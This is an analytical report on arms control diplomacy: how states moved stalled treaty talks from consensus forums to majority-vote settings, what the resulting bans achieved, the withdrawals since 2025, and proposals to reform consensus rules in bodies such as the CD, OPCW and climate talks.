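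In cyber talks, technology limits what states can promise, but they have still agreed on voluntary norms. Technology has mattered least so far in talks on autonomous weapons, despite years of argument over definitions, because the main opponents reject binding rules in principle. If those opponents ever agree to negotiate, verification could become a much larger problem.

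## When do states take stalled talks to another forum, and what do they get?

When opponents block a treaty in a forum that works by consensus, its supporters can take the issue elsewhere. Governments did this five times between 1996 and 2017, each time finishing a treaty under rules that allowed a vote. But the countries with most of the weapons have stayed out of several of these treaties, and since 2025 some members have begun to leave.

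Political scientists treat such moves as a form of bargaining. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argues that members of an organisation that performs badly can either complain and try to change it or leave, and that a believable threat to leave gives their complaints more weight. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane apply a related idea to governments in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). A dissatisfied coalition can take an issue to another existing institution, which they call regime shifting, as supporters of the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty did when they went to the General Assembly. It can also build a rival institution. Canada and Norway took a similar route when they organised new negotiations on landmines and cluster munitions.

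| Treaty | Failure behind the move | Who led it | Rule in the new forum | Time from failure to adopted text | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | India blocked the text in the CD, August 1996 | Australia | General Assembly vote | About three weeks | India, Pakistan, North Korea; the United States and China signed but have not ratified |
| Landmine ban | CCW review conference left anti-personnel mines legal, May 1996 | Canada, with Austria, Norway and others | Two thirds if consensus failed | 16 months | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
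| Cluster munitions ban | CCW review conference refused a mandate to negotiate, November 2006 | Norway, with Ireland, Austria, New Zealand and others | Two thirds if consensus failed | 18 months | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text, March 2013 | Kenya and 11 other states | General Assembly vote | Five days | Russia, India; the United States signed but has not ratified |
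| Nuclear weapons ban | NPT review conference failed, May 2015 | Austria, Mexico, Ireland and others | General Assembly rules, which allow voting | 26 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Taking a finished text to the General Assembly

India blocked the test ban after more than two years of negotiation in the Conference on Disarmament (CD). It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also objected to a clause that prevented the treaty from entering into force until 44 listed states, including India, had ratified it. Australia sent the text to the president of the General Assembly and asked for the Assembly's fiftieth session to resume. The Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

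Other governments were nervous about what they were doing. Ebo and Prizeman describe a letter in which Russia complained that Australia had departed from established practice. Russia went along with the vote because of the "exceptional nature of the situation", but insisted that it must not set a precedent. Australia said the same when it introduced the resolution.

All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises supported the test ban text, so taking it to a vote left the main possessors inside the agreement. The vote also prevented any single state from blocking adoption, but India kept its leverage because the treaty could not enter into force until India and the 43 other listed states had ratified it. By 2025 eight of the 44 had never ratified it and Russia had withdrawn its ratification, so the treaty was still not in force. The other four treaties needed between 30 and 50 ratifications,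 from any states, and each entered into force within four years.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used the same route in 2013. In October 2012, after a first conference had failed, the campaign group Article 36 and other organisations had endorsed a statement warning that keeping the consensus rule for the second conference risked "another failure, or a weak treaty".

*The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013) describes the last evening of that conference. Iran, North Korea and Syria complained, among other things, that the text favoured weapons exporters over importers. Mexico argued that the UN had no definition of consensus and urged the president to declare the treaty adopted without a vote. Russia and Iran objected, and China and India opposed any "manipulation of the rules of procedure".

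The General Assembly was already due to hear the conference president's report on 2 April, five days later. Kenya introduced a resolution to adopt the treaty, on behalf of 11 other states including Britain and the United States. It passed by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola, which had abstained, and Cape Verde, which had not voted, later said they had meant to vote in favour.

The Assembly voted on the text as the conference had left it, so supporters could not take back concessions they had made to reach consensus. Acheson and Fihn complained that the treaty covered few kinds of weapons, treated ammunition and parts incompletely, and did not make the arms trade more transparent. Supporters had weakened the text for sceptical governments, several of which then abstained. China abstained in 2013 but joined the treaty in 2020.

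### Starting again with the willing

The landmine talks had produced no agreed text of a ban that states could take to another forum. The CCW's first review conference had ended in May 1996 with new restrictions on anti-personnel mines but no ban. (The conference met in 1995 and 1996. Ebo and Prizeman date it to 1980, the year states adopted the CCW.) In October 1996, Canada hosted a strategy meeting in Ottawa for governments and campaigners who wanted a ban. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that states had not yet negotiated.

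Austria wrote a draft, and governments worked on it at a series of meetings in Europe. States had to endorse a declaration supporting a ban before they could take a full part in the final negotiation, held in Oslo in September 1997. This kept out governments that might have come only to argue against a ban. Norway, the host, had announced draft rules of procedure in advance. The rules were taken from the negotiations on the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions and allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible.

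The rule mattered most when the United States came to Oslo. It wanted exceptions for mines in Korea and for anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines, as well as a delay of several years. In a consensus forum, it could have blocked any treaty that lacked these changes. In Oslo the others could refuse, and the United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997.

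In 2007 Norway started a process on cluster munitions, which release many small bomblets over a wide area. It was very similar to the landmine process, which Patricia Lewis of the UN's disarmament research institute had written a year earlier was unlikely to be duplicated. A CCW review conference had declined to negotiate rules on cluster munitions in November 2006, a few months after Israel scattered them over southern Lebanon. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

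In Dublin that May, 107 states adopted the treaty. States again had to endorse a declaration of aims to take part fully. The organisers made concessions mainly to American allies that seemed likely to join. The treaty lets its members fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions, and its definition excludes some weapons with a few self-destructing bomblets. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010.

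Supporters of the nuclear ban had less reason to expect nuclear-armed states to join. These supporters began preparing several years before the 2015 NPT conference collapsed over plans for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2012 Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed a working group on nuclear disarmament open to all UN members, and three conferences in 2013 and 2014 examined what nuclear explosions would do to people. In December 2016 the General Assembly called a conference to negotiate the ban, and the conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining.

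The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, cast the only vote against. It said that the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification and undermined the NPT. Norway, whose government had changed in 2013, was no longer a supporter and stayed away from the negotiations.

### When supporters of a ban used the veto

In 2011 the main users and producers of cluster munitions wanted a new CCW protocol. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had stayed out of the Dublin treaty and were prepared to accept something weaker. The draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed newer ones that met certain technical standards, and it would have let states postpone some of the restrictions for up to 12 years.

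On the last day of the CCW's review conference that November, Costa Rica, speaking for about 50 states, told delegates that the text did not have consensus. Most of the objectors belonged to the Dublin treaty. They feared that a second, looser agreement would make the remaining cluster munitions look legitimate and give governments an excuse not to join the full ban. The ICRC had also warned that this would be the first time states adopted humanitarian rules weaker than those already in force. The CCW has still not adopted a protocol on cluster munitions.

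American officials said the protocol would have prohibited more than two million of their own cluster munitions, containing over 100 million bomblets. By comparison, the members of the Dublin treaty have together destroyed 179 million bomblets. If the American figure was right, the objectors gave up a large and fairly certain reduction to protect a standard that they hoped would influence the same countries later.

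Their decision is defensible only if the ban substantially affects countries outside it. The decision also shows that consensus does not always favour the most heavily armed states. Any state that prefers the existing rules can use a veto, and by 2011 those rules included a strong treaty that its supporters did not want diluted.

### What the successful moves had in common

Each move followed a failure that supporters could point to. When a CCW conference ended without a mandate, or three states blocked a treaty that more than 150 supported, diplomats could tell their governments that they had tried the proper forum. States find it harder to leave a forum that drifts without a clear failure. The nuclear ban fits this pattern least, since its preparations began well before the 2015 conference broke down.

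A small group of governments also has to organize the move. Canada and Norway paid for meetings, drafted invitations and set deadlines. Because they were respectable allies of the United States, other states could follow them without appearing to join a hostile bloc. In the General Assembly, Australia and Kenya had much less to do because the UN supplied the meeting and negotiators had already written the text. Because that text was ready, states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty five days after the talks stalled, compared with 18 months for the cluster munitions treaty.

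Campaigners mattered more to the landmine treaty than to the test ban. Vidar Helgesen, a state secretary in Norway's foreign ministry, wrote in the volume edited by Borrie and Martin Randin that an "unprecedented partnership" between governments and other organisations had been key to the landmine treaty's success. Surgeons and mine clearers could describe injuries they had treated and fields that farmers could not use. Australia needed little help from campaigners to bring the test ban to a vote, because nearly every government already wanted the treaty.

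The decision rule kept opponents from blocking a text, but the text could still be of little use without them. A treaty among willing states suited mines and cluster munitions because a country that gives them up protects civilians wherever its own army fights, even if its rivals keep them. Such a treaty is less suited to banning the production of fissile material. Pakistan has openly blocked talks on a ban in the CD, and supporters have had the votes to start them elsewhere, but they have only set up expert groups. A treaty without Pakistan would leave its production untouched, and India, whose restraint would depend partly on Pakistan and China, might then stay out too.

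The EU's code of conduct for space failed without a formal veto, largely because the EU wrote the draft before consulting most other governments. Canada, by contrast, invited others to help write a treaty, and they had a year to shape it.

### What members gave up

Members of the two humanitarian bans have mostly kept their promises. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of campaigners' annual survey, reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions. Nobody has accused a member of new use since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. Cluster munitions struck the north of Mali, a treaty member, in May 2026, but the researchers could not establish who used them. Landmine treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

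Even if these figures are right, the treaties may have achieved little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. Many European armies, for example, already considered their older cluster munitions unreliable and had no plans to fight the kind of large land war that would require them.

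Some of the countries that joined were important, so that objection goes too far if it means otherwise. Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, and Germany, France and Japan held large stocks. Under a consensus text that suited the United States and Russia, these governments would probably have kept some of the munitions they destroyed. More than 50 countries had once made landmines, and by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or kept the right to.

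It is harder to show that the other three treaties achieved results. None of the five recognised nuclear powers announced a test explosion in the 25 years after the 1996 vote on the test ban, but all of them had stopped testing before it. The test ban's monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty was not in force. The Arms Trade Treaty requires exporters to assess whether a buyer might use weapons to violate human rights or the laws of war, but each government makes that judgement itself, and the largest exporter, the United States, has not ratified the treaty. The nuclear ban has not led any state to dismantle weapons, as France predicted in 2017.

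### Do the bans influence countries that never joined?

When the great powers stay out of a treaty, its supporters mainly argue that a ban still makes the weapon disreputable, so even countries outside the treaty become reluctant to make, sell or use it. In 2013 Acheson and Fihn wrote that the landmine and cluster munitions treaties had virtually halted, or at least significantly reduced, the global trade in these weapons, including among non-members.

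There was evidence for this at the time, and more followed. In 2016 Textron, the last manufacturer of cluster munitions in the United States, which had not joined the treaty, said it would stop making them, after years of pressure from campaigners and a fall in orders. Israel, also outside the treaty, said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too (Carey 2026, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*).

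The landmine trade is weaker evidence because some of the restraint came before the 1997 treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992. Growing revulsion at the weapon may have caused both the American decision and the treaty.

Since 2022 the pattern has partly reversed. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions between July 2023 and October 2024. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make the weapons for the United States. North Korea seems to have supplied them to Russia. Handicap International lists 18 countries that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none of them is a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

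Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. None of the five is a party to the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine.

The same trade is now putting pressure on members. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, partly through Bulgarian companies. Bulgaria belongs to the treaty, which forbids members from transferring these weapons or helping anyone else do what it prohibits.

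Diplomatic support for the cluster munitions treaty has held up better than restraint in war. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that are not members of the treaty, voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it. But the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joining Russia. Voting for the resolution commits a non-member to almost nothing, so the 25 votes are weak evidence of what those governments would do in a war.

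The evidence fits a modest version of the supporters' argument. The bans seem to have made these weapons less attractive to produce and sell when few buyers urgently needed them. They did not restrain Russia, and the United States and Israel became less restrained once a large war created demand. However, nobody can say how many more cluster munitions countries would have used without the treaty, and armies that had destroyed their stocks could not send them to Ukraine.

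### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. According to the ICRC, no state had withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. Forty-seven countries condemned the decision. A working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference described it more mildly, as an exercise of Lithuania's national sovereignty (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

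Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026 (Handicap International, *Faktenblatt Landminen*, 2025). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The departing governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

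Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012. It now plans to acquire a million new ones (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*).

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the landmine treaty a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Russia, which never joined, has used mines widely in Ukraine, and the campaign's 2026 survey found that Ukraine had used them too.

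The exits reduced the landmine treaty's membership only slightly, from 166 to 162, because Lebanon joined while five states left, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But the countries that left had the most reason to want mines. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty. This supports the sceptics' view that such bans last where governments see little use for the weapon.

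Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to the highest annual casualty total since 2020, at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. The link between this total and the withdrawals is weak, because the total includes victims of other unexploded munitions, the first withdrawals took effect only days before the year ended, and the two worst-affected countries were Myanmar and Syria.

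States have also left treaties negotiated bilaterally or by consensus, so the exits should not be blamed on how the treaties were negotiated. The United States and the Soviet Union bilaterally agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the United States left that treaty in 2019. Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2023, although the Soviet Union had negotiated it by consensus. Including the main military powers in an agreement from the start does not keep them in it when they feel less secure.

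### Why the dual-use subjects have moved so little

Autonomous weapons come closest to meeting the conditions. The CCW conference of November 2026 failed publicly, but the expert group has agreed on elements of a text, and seven governments have already proposed a timetable for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots has campaigned since 2013, and supporters have shown in the General Assembly that they have the votes. They still lack a government willing to host talks and tell the United States and Russia that the others will continue without them. The CCW's new mandate, which runs until 2028, makes finding one harder.

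A treaty without the main military powers could still be worth having if it restricted how weapons are used. A government could promise not to deploy machines that select people as targets and keep that promise whatever its rivals did, as it could with landmines. But members would have more trouble proving that they had complied. A government can invite observers to watch it destroy a stockpile of mines, whereas a drone that can attack without human approval may look the same as one that cannot. Campaigners would also find it harder to document the harm, since investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

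The Biological Weapons Convention's supporters had a better text in 2001 than landmine campaigners had in 1996. Tibor Tóth's draft protocol was complete, and European governments could have taken it to the General Assembly, as Australia had done with the test ban. But all five recognised nuclear powers backed Australia's text, while the protocol had just lost US support. A landmine ban reduces the number of mines even if few countries join, but an inspection system mostly produces information about the countries that let inspectors in, so few governments wanted one without the United States.

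Other forums handle some biological arms control, but only the parts that do not need universal membership, such as the Australia Group's export controls and the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged attacks. Neither gives inspectors a right to visit laboratories.

On outer space, governments have moved the discussion from the CD to the General Assembly and its working groups but have not started negotiating a treaty there. Russia and China have a text ready, but Western governments would not join a treaty based on it, and no neutral group has a competing draft. Few countries can attack satellites, so a treaty among only willing countries might mostly bind those that can't. The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests suits a group of willing countries better, because each country that keeps it creates less debris. Russia, China and India have not made the pledge.

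In cyber security, governments finished the Cybercrime Convention under rules that allowed a vote if consensus failed, but it deals mainly with criminals. On the conduct of states themselves, the rival camps have used votes in the General Assembly to create forums and then returned to consensus inside them. No group of governments has tried to write a separate treaty banning, say, attacks on hospitals' computers. Such a ban would meet some of the conditions, because a state could observe it alone and campaigners could document the harm to patients. But governments that conduct cyber operations usually deny them, so a state could join the ban, keep attacking in secret and still claim credit for signing.

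## Can a consensus forum be repaired from within?

When supporters of a treaty leave a consensus forum, the weapon's main owners usually do not join them. Some governments and researchers would rather stay and change how the forum decides. Their proposals range from setting a timetable by majority vote to suspending a member. These measures have worked best where the rules allowed them before the dispute began.

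### The case for consensus, and the reply

Defenders of consensus argue that rules on weapons work only if the states that own the weapons accept them. Duarte (2013), in *How to Revitalize Disarmament Efforts*, reports that many governments, including all five recognised nuclear powers, want to leave the rules of the Conference on Disarmament (CD) as they are.

Smaller states value the veto too. Costa Rica and about 50 other states used it in 2011 to stop a weak protocol on cluster munitions. Consensus makes a large power listen to small delegations that it could ignore under majority voting once it had enough votes elsewhere.

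There are good reasons to require consensus on a final text, but much less reason to require it before talks can begin. A state that lets talks start can still argue its case, block the result or refuse to sign. Pakistan, for example, could have used talks on fissile material to press for limits on India's existing stocks, but it blocked the Conference on Disarmament's work in 2009 before those talks could begin. It may have feared growing pressure to accept a bad treaty once negotiations were under way.

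Duarte, a former UN high representative for disarmament affairs, doubts that new procedures would achieve much. He blames a lack of trust between governments and dismisses "procedural gimmicks". *Disarmament Machinery* (2010), from the UN's disarmament research institute, argues instead that negotiating bodies should be able to work in all conditions. Duarte is convincing about votes on substance, since no voting rule will make a nuclear power disarm. But governments need far less trust to start a discussion than to give up a weapon.

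### Majority votes on procedure

In 2006, the Blix Commission, an international panel on weapons of mass destruction chaired by former chief UN weapons inspector Hans Blix, called the Conference on Disarmament's wholesale use of consensus "a relic of the Cold War". It proposed letting two thirds of the members present and voting adopt the programme of work and take other procedural decisions. If all 65 members voted, 44 votes would be enough.

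The CD has not adopted the proposal. One objection is that a programme of work is not purely procedural if it also sets negotiating mandates. *Disarmament Machinery* suggests separating the two, so that members would agree on mandates by consensus and vote only on the schedule. This would have made a difference in 2009, when Pakistan accepted the mandates but not the timetable. In most other years it would have changed little, because members disagreed about the mandates themselves.

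The same paper discusses two informal understandings that would leave the written rule unchanged. Members could promise to block a procedural decision only if it would particularly harm their own national interest, or they could agree not to block a procedural step that more than 90 per cent of members support. In the CD, that threshold is 59 of 65 members, so it would take seven holdouts to stop the work instead of one. According to the paper, some governments would probably reject even this as a "slippery slope" towards voting on everything.

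In February 2026, Ebo and Prizeman returned to the idea of requiring consensus only for substantive outcomes, suggesting that states consider it. The UN General Assembly did something similar in September 2024 with the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. Russia proposed an amendment just before the adoption. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not act on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the result. The majority needed a vote only to get past the procedural obstacle, and it could hold one because the Assembly's rules already allowed it.

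### A lower threshold for political texts

Ebo and Prizeman also suggest different thresholds for different outcomes. States would need consensus for commitments they must carry out at home, but a smaller majority could adopt a political declaration.

The UN's programme on the illegal trade in small arms, a political agreement from 2001, has rules that permit voting. Its 2006 review conference ended without an outcome document because governments disagreed about civilian gun ownership and about supplying armed groups, and nobody called a vote. In 2018, when two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition, the conference did vote. The outvoted states stayed in the forum, and its members went back to adopting documents by consensus.

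The distinction between binding and political texts may not be the best one, though, because a state that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to join it, while a conference's declaration appears to speak for everyone who attended. Ebo and Prizeman make a more useful distinction in a footnote, where they think flexible procedures could suit some rules based on the laws of war, whereas limits on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would restrict use rather than possession, so a flexible procedure could suit it.

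### Adoption without a vote

Dissociation can also allow a text to be adopted despite objections, as it did with the 2023 framework on ammunition management. Russia disliked the framework's references to gender and to treaties that not every state has joined. In June 2025, when governments met to prepare to implement the framework, Russia said it would neither comply with it nor submit reports.

The other governments lost little by this, because the framework consists of voluntary guidelines, and a country that stores its shells more safely protects the people living near the depot whatever Russia does. The same method would be much less useful for a weapons limit that Russia's neighbours would accept only if Russia did.

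Dissociation also depends entirely on the objector. Russia chose to dissociate itself, and the other states could not have made it do so. Ebo and Prizeman see a further risk that governments will start to treat agreements as "à la carte", picking the parts they like. They suggest distinguishing between dissociation from side issues and dissociation from the core of a text.

### Consensus minus one

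Under consensus minus one, a body can act against a member without that member's agreement. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, adopted this exception by consensus in January 1992. It covers "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of the organisation's commitments. It allows only political steps that apply outside the territory of the state concerned.

In July 1992 the other members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe used its "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then consisting of Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. The suspension lasted until 2000. It did not stop the war, and Yugoslavia retaliated by refusing to extend the organisation's monitoring missions in Kosovo and two other regions, which had to leave in 1993. The members could make decisions without Yugoslavia's consent, but they still needed its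 permission to work on its territory.

The exception also fails if the accused state has even one ally. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the OSCE could not have suspended Russia without the agreement of Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade from its territory. In the CCW, the other parties could not use such a rule to open treaty talks on autonomous weapons, because the United States and Israel have also voted against negotiations.

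### Voting in the chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members must seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair defers the decision for 24 hours, after which two thirds of those present and voting can adopt it. For about two decades, members rarely used this power at their conferences.

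In June 2018, a special conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A joint UN and OPCW team had done this work until Russia vetoed its renewal, and Britain and its allies then asked the OPCW to take it over. Russia argued that only the UN Security Council could give the organisation such a role. The OPCW's new team later blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights.

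Under consensus, Russia or Syria could have blocked both decisions. The votes led to an official finding of responsibility, but they could not force the Syrian government to fully declare its remaining chemical weapons or give them up.

The votes also coincided with greater division in the organisation. In November 2018 the members had to vote even on the budget, which passed by 99 to 27, and neither the 2018 nor the 2023 review conference agreed on a final document. The use of chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England had already set members against each other, so it would be unfair to blame the votes for all of the division. Members could still reach consensus, and in November 2019 they agreed without a vote to add Novichok nerve agents, the type used in the English attack, to the convention's most tightly controlled list.

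### Chairs who overrule an objection

A chair can also declare that consensus exists despite an objection. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia objected to the main texts because it thought they would allow far too much warming. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said that consensus required the absence of any explicit objection, as Third World Network reported. But the conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, said that "the rule of consensus does not mean unanimity," according to Climate Action. She noted Bolivia's objection and gaveled the texts through.

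The decisions stood, including the creation of the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, writes that the meeting stretched the idea of consensus further than ever before in the climate talks. Espinosa could do this because most delegates were applauding and the only formal objection came from Bolivia, a small country with few ways to retaliate.

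A ruling against Russia two years later caused more trouble. At the 2012 conference in Doha, the president gavelled through an extension of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, while Russia was trying to object. In June 2013 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine responded by demanding a discussion of how the talks made decisions, and they blocked the agenda of one of the main negotiating bodies for an entire two-week session.

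In arms control, the president of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty conference declined to follow Espinosa's example and overrule the three states that objected. The CCW's draft rules would make such a ruling hard to overturn, but Russia could then block the agenda of the next meeting, as it did in the climate talks. *Disarmament Machinery* suggests a milder use of the chair's authority in the CD, in which the president would announce that an overwhelming majority wanted to proceed and ask whether anyone objected. Any state could still object, but it would have to do so openly instead of in private consultations.

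### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer has a more durable solution. It distinguishes between adjustments, which change limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and amendments, which add new chemicals or new kinds of obligation.

Adjustments can change how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. They can also change a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a number that expresses how much damage a tonne of it does compared with a standard chemical. The procedure has four steps:

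1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with two thirds of the votes cast, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
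4. The UN notifies all parties of the decision, which normally takes effect six months later.

Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote on a proposed cut. If all 100 developing countries and 20 of the others vote in favour, the proposal has 80 per cent of the votes but still fails, because it also needs a majority of the other group, or 26 votes. This rule prevents either group from imposing a cut on the other.

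An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. This is compatible with the principle that states are bound only by what they accept, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, but withdrawal would be costly because the parties restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

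The treaty originally required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in Copenhagen in 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties. The parties have adopted all their adjustments by consensus, so the option to vote has served only as a threat.

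Amendments are slower and bind only the countries that ratify them. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to control HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

A weapons treaty could reassure states that own the weapon by adapting the Montreal Protocol's voting rules. The protocol's 1987 text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the largest consumers could together block any change. In 1990, the parties replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. A weapons treaty could similarly require a majority of the owners and a majority of the other parties. No single owner could then block a decision, though most of the owners together could.

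The Chemical Weapons Convention has a related procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of chemicals. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change, it takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the question goes to the full conference, which can vote.

Both procedures depend on an existing treaty with measurable limits. They can update that treaty as technology changes, but they cannot help governments that have not yet agreed on any limits.

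### Consensus to change consensus

In a forum that decides everything by consensus, a state that benefits from the veto can use it to block any attempt to remove it. The Conference on Disarmament adopts its own rules by consensus, so any of its 65 members can stop the Blix Commission's proposal.

The UN climate talks ran into the same difficulty in November 2026, at their 31st annual conference (COP31) in Antalya, Turkey. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they need consensus for nearly everything. On 22 November, two days late, the conference failed to adopt its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the text. It lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia and others refused to accept such references. The Turkish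 president of the conference, Murat Kurum, did not attempt a ruling like Espinosa's. "I understand that there is no agreement on this text," he said, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026).

Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the COP climate negotiations, blamed the consensus rule but saw no easy way to replace it. "You also need consensus to change consensus," he said in The New Indian Express's *Bad COP, worse COP* (2026).

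A consensus forum may have a legal way to introduce voting without consensus. The climate convention allows three quarters of the parties voting to adopt an amendment if consensus fails, and Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this route in 2011 to introduce voting. But an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it, which could leave some parties under a voting rule and others outside it. The parties have not adopted the amendment. Goodfellow (2026), a supporter of voting, reports in the blog *The COP we need* that COP31 set the proposal aside on its opening day.

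An early draft of the main text proposed consultations on how the talks make decisions, but it described the process as "consensus based", and the proposal failed along with the rest of the text. A separate agenda item on decision-making, which dates from Russia's protest in 2013, also ended without agreement and moved automatically to the next conference. Panama had gone further in a letter quoted by Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP We Need #6*. It demanded simple-majority decisions when consensus fails and threatened to object to any outcome that did not reform the rules.

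A vote might not have produced the text reformers wanted. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, say that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries for a plan to move away from fossil fuels. They also say that more than 100 developing countries did not support it. The convention has fewer than 200 parties, so the two figures cannot both be right. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for an organisation critical of the EU, also describe many developing countries defending consensus.

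On 3 December the UN's climate secretariat announced reforms, including more continuity between conferences and more advice for the countries that preside over them. According to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), the reforms do not end decision-making by consensus.

Reform would be easier in BWC review conferences and the outer space committee, which are already allowed to vote. Their members would only have to change their practice. *Disarmament Machinery* suggests that the CCW's rules also leave voting possible, because they refer to the convention's article on amendments. That reading is doubtful, since the article sets no majority for adopting a protocol, and a president who relied on it would probably face the same objections as one who overruled Russia.

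### Repairs that suit a new body

Most of these changes are easier to make before a body has begun work, when no state yet has a veto to lose:

| Change | In an existing consensus forum | In a new body |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes on procedure | Needs consensus | Can go into the first rules, as in the Arms Trade Treaty's |
| Lower threshold for political texts | Needs consensus, unless the rules already allow votes | Can go into the first rules |
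| Dissociation | Possible now, if the objector is willing | Possible without a special rule |
| Consensus minus one | Needs the consent of states that might become its target | Easier to accept before there is an obvious target |
| Two-thirds vote on substance | Needs consensus or an amendment, unless the rules already allow it | Can go into the founding treaty |
| Overruling a few objections | Depends on a bold chair | Rules can state how many objections block a decision |
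| Binding adjustments to limits | Needs an amendment that states ratify | Can go into the founding treaty |

States can still foresee who is likely to lose a vote, so a new body with strong voting rules may attract fewer of the major powers. Those powers should most easily accept majority votes on procedure, which would leave them a veto over the final text, and adjustments that require separate majorities, which they could still block by acting together.

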